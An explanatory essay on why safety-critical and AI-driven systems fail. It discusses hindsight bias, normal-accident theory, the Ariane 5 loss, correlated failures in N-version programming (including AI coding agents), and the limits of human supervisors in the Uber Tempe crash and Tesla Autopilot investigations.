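Once people know about the Cruise crash, "check for a person under the car before moving" seems an obvious requirement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while people told that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups told that a different outcome had happened also rated that outcome as more likely than the uninformed group did.

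The participants apparently did not notice the effect. In later experiments, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but they still rated it as too likely. He and Ruth Beyth also asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened.

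The same bias affects judgments about precautions. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a bridge operator to guard against a flood. Only 24% of those judging in advance thought a flood likely enough to justify the cost, while 57% of those judging after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to pay.

If an accident seems foreseeable to someone who has just read about it, that is weak evidence against the company. Notes that analysts wrote before the accident are much better evidence of what they could have known. But hindsight bias doesn't excuse every missed hazard. Cruise's engineers could have asked what the car would do if it misread a collision, even without foreseeing that a Nissan would throw someone in front of it.

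### Predicting the kind of failure, but not the event

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conceded that their rule, that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X, "may seem trivial". If the chance of failure in each use stays the same, at least one failure becomes almost certain with enough use. At one in a million per use, the chance is 63% after a million uses and 99.995% after ten million. But if the system keeps improving, failure is not inevitable. If a machine has an expected 0.1 failures in its first year, and that number halves every year after that, the expected total over all time is 0.2 and the chance that it ever fails is about 18%.

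The rule also sets no deadline for failure, so no observation can refute it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write of security systems: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." By that standard, the US Navy's 54 years without losing a submarine in its SUBSAFE programme would show only that a failure had not happened yet.

Their specific predictions are easier to test. They predicted that:

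- joke-writing software would sometimes fail to be funny
- AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways that a human doctor would not
- software for screening employees would be systematically biased and so hire low performers
- a robot exploring Mars would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater

The hiring prediction was partly right. Amazon's experimental hiring tool reportedly had a gender bias, but Amazon had started work on it before the prediction, and a biased tool doesn't necessarily choose people who do the job badly. The closest match for the Mars prediction is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which damaged its rotor blades in a hard landing in January 2024, probably because its navigation system could not track its movement over nearly featureless sand. The prediction was right that a robot would misjudge its surroundings, but it was wrong about the terrain and the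 type of accident, and it included no date.

Predicting a kind of failure is much easier than predicting its place, time and size. Many people expected that a self-driving car would one day kill a pedestrian, but nobody could have predicted that it would happen in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The Yampolskiy rule is of little use for predicting such details, but it usefully prompts designers to ask what will happen when a system fails at its task. AECL would have kept hardware interlocks in the Therac-25 if it had assumed that the software would eventually select the wrong mode.

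The kinds of failure that developers name in advance don't match what happens later. In *AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,000 distinct risks from nearly 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their AI models, and compared them with risks named by researchers and with the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and researchers more about effects on society. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incidents. Developers may mention fraud less partly because a model card describes a model, while fraud depends on who uses it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that evaluations before release check for failures that people anticipate, and that real use produces others.

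Forecasters can estimate the total number of incidents without identifying each one in advance. A statistical model fitted to the AI Incident Database projected that the yearly number of recorded incidents would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, with misuse, misinformation and system safety failures growing fastest. The recorded count has recently grown by about 55% a year, which would make it nine times higher in five years, so the forecast mostly extends the current trend. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the method did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better than the average in 2024, when the count jumped.

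Such a forecast can help a regulator decide how many investigators to hire, but it can't help an engineer decide what to repair. It also predicts only what editors will record, and the forecasters note that one person compiled half of the reports in the database.

### Whether the warnings were already there

One objection is that many accidents follow clear warnings that people ignored, so engineers don't need better foresight. Patients and physicists reported Therac-25 overdoses that AECL called impossible. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash came less than five months after the first. Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020) observe in *AI Fails* that aviation researchers had studied the burdens automation puts on people for decades before the same problems appeared in partly automated cars.

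Leveson's clearest example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were heating a reactor that contained ethylbenzene and catalyst pellets. Tests had once shown that the two would not react, and everyone at the plant believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. But the composition of the pellets had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had happened at other Shell plants, without an explosion. Before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, company audits had identified serious risks, and managers had discouraged staff from reporting problems.

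These cases show that better use of existing information would have prevented some accidents, but not that warnings are usually easy to recognise. Investigators start from an accident and look for the signs that pointed to it, and they rarely count the similar signs that led nowhere. Suppose a company receives 1,000 warnings a year, of which five concern a deadly hazard. Its reviewers pick out four of those five, but also wrongly flag 10% of the other 995. They then have about 104 warnings to investigate, only four of which concern the hazard. The operator of a Therac-25 that stopped 40 times a day similarly had to distinguish a few dangerous stops from many harmless ones.

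Some warnings take little effort to check, however, and a company can decide in advance which ones it will always follow up. Leveson proposes that analysts write down the assumptions on which a design's safety depends, and that the company check them whenever something changes. At Moerdijk, the list would have included "the catalyst does not react with ethylbenzene", and a new catalyst would have required a new test. This works only for assumptions that analysts realise they are making, but it doesn't require them to predict an explosion.

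Older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors would have learned of those incidents later, or not at all.

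## Interactions between parts, and backups that fail together

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems, no amount of foresight could prevent every accident. He developed this idea after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back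 the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

### Perrow's argument

Each of these failures was minor, and the operators could not see how they combined. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Its interactions were complex, meaning parts affected one another outside the normal sequence of production, often in ways nobody expected. It also had tight coupling, which Perrow defined as "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *When Accidents Are Normal*). With tight coupling, a fault can spread before people work out what is happening.

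A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but its engineers know where the water will go if it breaks. A university has many unexpected interactions, but its staff usually have weeks to sort them out. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, several small faults will sooner or later combine in a way that the operators can't understand in time, however competent they are.

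Perrow called such accidents "normal" even though he considered them rare. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote, in an excerpt reproduced by How We Learn Reading Room (2022). Their rarity didn't reassure him, because a rare accident can still be a catastrophe.

Perrow also warned that safeguards add parts, and so add interactions. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device. Princeton University Press, in its summary of *Normal Accidents*, gives the example of Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

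Perrow thought better management could not fully solve the problem, because complex interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. When interactions are complex, people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for improvising and so needs fixed procedures and central control. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He was more hopeful about air traffic control, where better organisation and technology had already reduced both complexity and coupling.

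### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power plant to learn why these dangerous operations had so few accidents. They called these operations high-reliability organisations. Leaders there put safety first, several people checked the same critical task, and staff trained constantly and reported their own mistakes.

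These researchers also responded to Perrow's dilemma about control, arguing that an organisation can be centralised at some moments and decentralised at others. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but when aircraft are landing, authority moves to whoever knows most about the immediate problem. Even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can stop a landing.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American military's record with nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, but Sagan found many close calls, some involving the safeguards themselves.

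One of them was a bomber that flew near Thule, a base in Greenland with a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it or only its communications had failed. But the bomber carried hydrogen bombs. If it crashed near the base and one of them exploded, the radar and the bomber would both go silent, as they would in an attack. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan concluded that his evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the military had often learned little from close calls, because the people involved had reasons to hide or excuse them.

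Leveson objects to both theories. She thinks Perrow gives up too early, since engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a system. She criticizes the high-reliability school for treating reliability and safety as the same thing, since a part can do exactly what its specification says and still cause an accident. She also doubts that aircraft carriers are as tightly coupled as high-reliability researchers suppose, since a pilot who can't land safely can usually fly round and try again.

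Leveson's favourite example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When the legs unfolded, their sensors probably sent a brief false signal of a landing, as engineers knew they might, and the software accepted it and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software all worked as designed. Leveson treats such accidents as failures of control. In this case, nobody had enforced the rule that the engines must keep running until the craft lands. She counts regulators and managers as controllers, along with pilots and programs, and STPA is her method for finding where their control could fail.

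### What evidence could separate the theories

Past accidents don't easily settle this dispute. If a complex plant has an accident, Perrow's supporters can cite it as evidence for his theory, and if it has none, they can say it hasn't run long enough. The optimists can say that any organisation with a bad accident wasn't highly reliable after all. With hindsight, an investigator can nearly always find a missing control, as Leveson's theory predicts.

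In a fairer test, judges would rate the complexity and coupling of many systems without knowing their accident records. Researchers could then compare accident rates at plants of the same design under different managers, and a large difference would support the high-reliability school. Perrow's theory would gain support if the best-run complex plants still had more accidents from combined faults than the best-run simple ones. To test Leveson's theory, engineers could add the controls her method recommends to some plants and see whether those plants then had fewer accidents than similar plants without the controls.

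Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether pessimists or optimists are right about the risk. Suppose the pessimists expect one per 5,000 plant-years and the optimists one per 20,000. Over 30 years, the expected number of accidents at a hundred plants would be 0.6 on the pessimists' estimate and 0.15 on the optimists'. The chance of no accident would be 55% on the first estimate and 86% on the second, so thirty years without one would be only weak evidence for the optimists. Near misses are more common, but organisations that report them honestly look worse than those that hide them.

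The limited evidence suggests that organisation matters a great deal. The US Navy's submarine record under SUBSAFE would be surprising if management made little difference. That record is consistent with Perrow's view, since he claimed only that good management can't prevent every accident. His warning about safeguards holds up better than his pessimism about whole industries, because engineers can check it for each backup.

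### When a second copy helps

Suppose a sensor wears out on one flight in 1,000. If a second, equally reliable sensor fails independently, both will fail on only one flight in a million. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume independence when hardware wears out or breaks, provided the copies have separate casings and power supplies and are well shielded from each other and their surroundings.

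The benefit shrinks quickly if the copies share a weakness. If one in twenty sensor failures has a cause that also disables the other sensor, both will fail on about one flight in 20,000, fifty times as often as if they failed independently. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triple backup.

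Software doesn't wear out. A design error is in every copy from the first day, so two computers that run the same program on the same input will normally make the same mistake. An identical backup can help only when the error also depends on something else, such as the state of the computer's memory. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy survived 82% of the software failures, because many bugs appear only when a computer's memory is in a particular state, and the two computers were rarely in the same state.

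### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, and both ran the same software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket swerved, broke up and destroyed itself.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the measuring unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but engineers kept it, apparently because they didn't want to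 change software that worked.

This part of the program copied a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed into a space of 16 bits, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity and believed that those variables could never get too large. This number was one of the three. It stayed small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number no longer fitted.

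The number was no longer needed by then, and the error alone need not have destroyed the rocket. But the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That makes sense if the cause is a broken part, because a healthy backup can take over. Here the standby unit had already shut down for the same reason. The active unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had never happened.

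The Inquiry Board found that the whole programme was biased towards protecting against random failures. The design treated software as correct until shown to be faulty, and the board recommended treating it as faulty until shown to be correct. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA accepted all the recommendations.

Testing could have caught the fault. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the measuring units, so no test checked how the units would behave on it. In the full flight simulations, engineers replaced the units with a software model. After the accident, simulations with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

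The Ariane 5 accident partly supports each of the theories. An unneeded program interfered with flight control, and the failure spread faster than anyone could react, as Perrow would expect. The accident also fits Leveson's account closely, since the units shut down exactly as their specification required. But people could have understood the interaction, and a test that the board considered feasible would have exposed it.

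### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is meant to avoid the errors that identical programs share. Separate teams write different versions of a program, which run at once and vote on the answer. The reliability calculations for such systems assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested this assumption.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile against an incoming threat. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

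Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Many of the shared errors came from geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot about 180. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time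 programmer shared several faults with others.

In the published counts, an average version failed about 700 times in the million tests, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. A system that fails only when both versions fail would therefore have failed about 54 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together about 0.4 times, more than 1,900 times less often than a single version. So adding a second version greatly reduced failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 35.

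Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by other researchers confirmed the main finding.

### Why independent teams fail together

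Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen even if the teams never influence one another. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on a particular input. Some inputs are harder than others, so p varies. On any one input, two independent teams both fail with probability p × p. The chance that they both fail on a random input is the average of p² over all inputs. The variance of p, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, is by definition the average of p² minus the square of the average of p. Therefore:

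E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

E means the average, and (E[p])² is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic problem some inputs are harder than others, so two versions will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose a program can receive 1,000 inputs, all equally likely. On 990 of them, no team's version ever fails, and on each of the other ten, each team's version has a 10% chance of failing.

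| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both fail, if failures were independent | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both fail, in fact | 0.01 × 0.1² | 1 in 10,000 |

The two versions fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the input must be one of the ten hard ones, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%. The two-version system still fails only a tenth as often as a single program.

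Two versions of a program are less likely to fail together if their teams find different inputs hard. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model in which each team must use a different method, such as another programming language. If the ten inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two versions never fail together, whereas independent versions occasionally would. But a manager who requires different methods can't be sure the teams will make different mistakes.

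### Different programs from AI, and in aircraft

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write software. They asked each of 23 models from several companies to write the program in three programming languages. Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. On 429 of the million tests that followed, at least two versions failed together, compared with 115 expected. Many versions drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' models.

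Voting still reduced failures: the average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the programs' average. Without it, that average would be about 173. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some tests. Voting protected well against a single bad program, but much less well against a mistake that many programs shared.

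Averages can also mislead an engineer who has to choose one system. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups were considerably worse than some single programs. Testing can't easily identify the bad combinations when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would almost never fail together. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers would believe the system was hundreds of times safer than it is.

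Airbus used different versions of the software on its A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against this for its 777. Separate teams would have had to limit their contact with the engineers who designed the system, and that contact helps catch errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one kind of processor. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in any system with diverse software, but they thought the evidence too thin to show how much the diversity had contributed.

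Using different versions of a program is easiest where there is a safe way to respond when they disagree. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turn red if two programs give different results. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, the wing surfaces that help it fly slowly. If their results differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected itself, and the crew followed backup procedures to land without it.

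## Human supervisors who must notice and intervene

Like the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, many designs rely on a person to take over when the automation can't cope. That person has to do five things in order:

1. Watch the system and its surroundings.
2. Notice that something is wrong.
3. Understand what it is.
4. Decide what to do.
5. Act before the harm occurs.

Any step can fail, and each one takes time. At Three Mile Island, the operators were watching their instruments but misunderstood an indicator light. Grid operators have missed a growing blackout because their alarms had stopped working. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would complete the last three steps within seconds.

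### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies, when the process is already behaving abnormally.

The operator also gets less practice for those emergencies. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new level with very few adjustments, but after months of only watching, the same person may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and an operator needs time to learn its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time. She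 also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

Checking the computer's decisions is also hard. A company installs the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so a supervisor can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good automatic controller can even hide a fault until it can no longer compensate for it.

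Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if that response can't be made reliable and the failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. She thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

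Although her point about lost practice applies less to drivers who still drive by hand on most days, her point about attention applies more, because a person supervising a car often has only a few seconds to respond.

### How long people can watch, and how fast they can take over

Bainbridge claimed that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She relied on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, in which air force cadets watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later one. Her claim is too strong, since the cadets still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps in the second hour. But they had about 24 an hour to look for, while the supervisor of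 a good automated car may wait weeks for one signal.

Researchers have also measured how long drivers need to take back control, mostly in simulators. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency, and the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers 31 metres every second:

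| Time to take over | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 metres |
| 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
| 5 seconds | 156 metres |
| 10 seconds | 313 metres |
| 26 seconds | about 800 metres |

Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent, so the longest times don't apply to emergencies. However, most of these studies used an alarm, so drivers didn't have to notice the problem themselves. The studies also usually measured the time until the driver first steered or braked, whether or not that was the right response.

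A driver can see a danger and still fail to avoid it. In a test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Twenty-one of them hit the object even though they were looking at it, having expected the car to deal with it.

### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. At 9:58 p.m., the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System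 and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software changes this to "other", an unknown object, and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changes to "bicycle", and then the software predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
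| 1.5 | It changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It changes to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph |

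The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating her as something that had just appeared, even though she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be trying to cross. Uber knew people did this, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators they routinely encountered them.

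When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it would only make the impact less severe.

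The delay probably mattered a great deal. The car was travelling at 43 mph, about 19 metres per second, and the NTSB gives 0.92 g as the deceleration it could achieve on that road. At that rate the car needed about 21 metres to stop, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test in Britain, the standard car also either avoided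 a dummy or slowed considerably.

That left the operator as the main protection. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the first lap of the route. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

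Uber had made inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person to run more cars. A camera recorded the operator's face, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. When Uber checked, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules over about ten months. This operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less attentive.

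### How the blame was divided

The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged only the operator, with negligent homicide. A county prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone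 while the show played on her own phone beside her. They also argued that such a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had left her alone in the car.

The operator wasn't doing her job, whichever phone she was looking at. A criminal conviction would not have changed that job, but a company that knows people supervise badly can change it, and Uber did so after the crash. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that raised an alarm when the operator looked away for several seconds, removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

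### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Unlike Uber's operators, who were trained employees, the ordinary drivers who supervise Tesla's Autopilot receive no special training. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, into 956 reported crashes. NHTSA excluded about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

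NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how long drivers had to react. In 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for this long:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of the crashes where investigators could tell, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's test for being engaged. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot checked drivers' attention only weakly but drove well enough to encourage trust. It also discouraged drivers from adjusting the steering, because it resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas competing systems paused and resumed by themselves. In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic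 steering by accident and drifted out of the lane or off the road.

The investigation started from crashes, so it doesn't show how often Autopilot users paid attention and avoided a crash. It also can't establish a crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. The evidence that the attention check failed is much stronger than any evidence about whether Autopilot is more dangerous than manual driving. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

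Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also driver assistance, despite its name. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 Teslas to determine whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal. Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters report that the agency is concerned that the cameras failed to detect glare or dust, or that the system alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. A driver who has been looking elsewhere has no time to respond to an alert that late.

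The regulator opened another inquiry in October 2025, into traffic violations such as running red lights. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that the inquiry covered 2.88 million Teslas and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

Red lights are hard even for an attentive supervisor, because a car that is about to brake looks the same as one that isn't. A car that approaches a red light at 45 mph and normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would start braking about 67 metres before the line. An emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared takes about 25 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes as usual therefore has 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds, to realise that it won't and start braking hard. The average takeover in the 129 studies took longer than that.

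Sometimes the driver causes the crash. After a Tesla crashed into a Texas home in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. This suggests that the software was not at fault, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

### Whether monitoring the driver helps

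A car can check its driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel or by watching the driver's eyes with a camera. These checks change behaviour, but not always as intended. In a 2024 study by the insurers' research body IIHS, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and triggered about 3,900 attention warnings over some 12,000 miles. They nearly always responded quickly, and only 16 warnings escalated. But they also learned how much attention the system required, and did other things more often between warnings.

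A driver who isn't looking at the road can fool a wheel sensor more easily than a camera, so cameras should work better. But the drivers in Victor's study were looking straight at the object they hit. A camera can confirm that a driver is watching, but not that the driver has understood the danger or decided to act.

The evidence that driver assistance itself prevents crashes is weak. In 2024 IIHS and a sister organisation compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found no convincing benefit beyond that of simpler safety features. Tesla publishes lower crash rates for Autopilot than for manual driving, but the researcher Noah Goodall found that much of the advantage disappeared after he accounted for people using Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer.

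Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. A partnership of carmakers and the US government reported in January 2025 that the technology cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The roles are reversed here: a person drives and the machine monitors for rare emergencies. This suits both better, because machines don't get bored. Uber had switched off this kind of protection in the car that crashed in Tempe.

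### Remote help for driverless cars

Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless car that began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Driverless cars must handle sudden emergencies themselves. For slower problems, many stop or wait where they are and ask a person for help, which resembles Bainbridge's advice about shutting down.

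At Waymo, remote staff see the car's camera feeds and respond to requests from its software, such as to confirm whether a road is closed. They can also suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the car and can reject it. The staff don't steer or brake remotely. Some other companies allow remote driving, which depends much more on a fast, unbroken connection.

With this arrangement, people don't have to monitor the car continuously, because it alerts them when it needs help. But the car has to detect that it needs help. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had assessed the collision incorrectly, and it pulled over without waiting for a person's advice.

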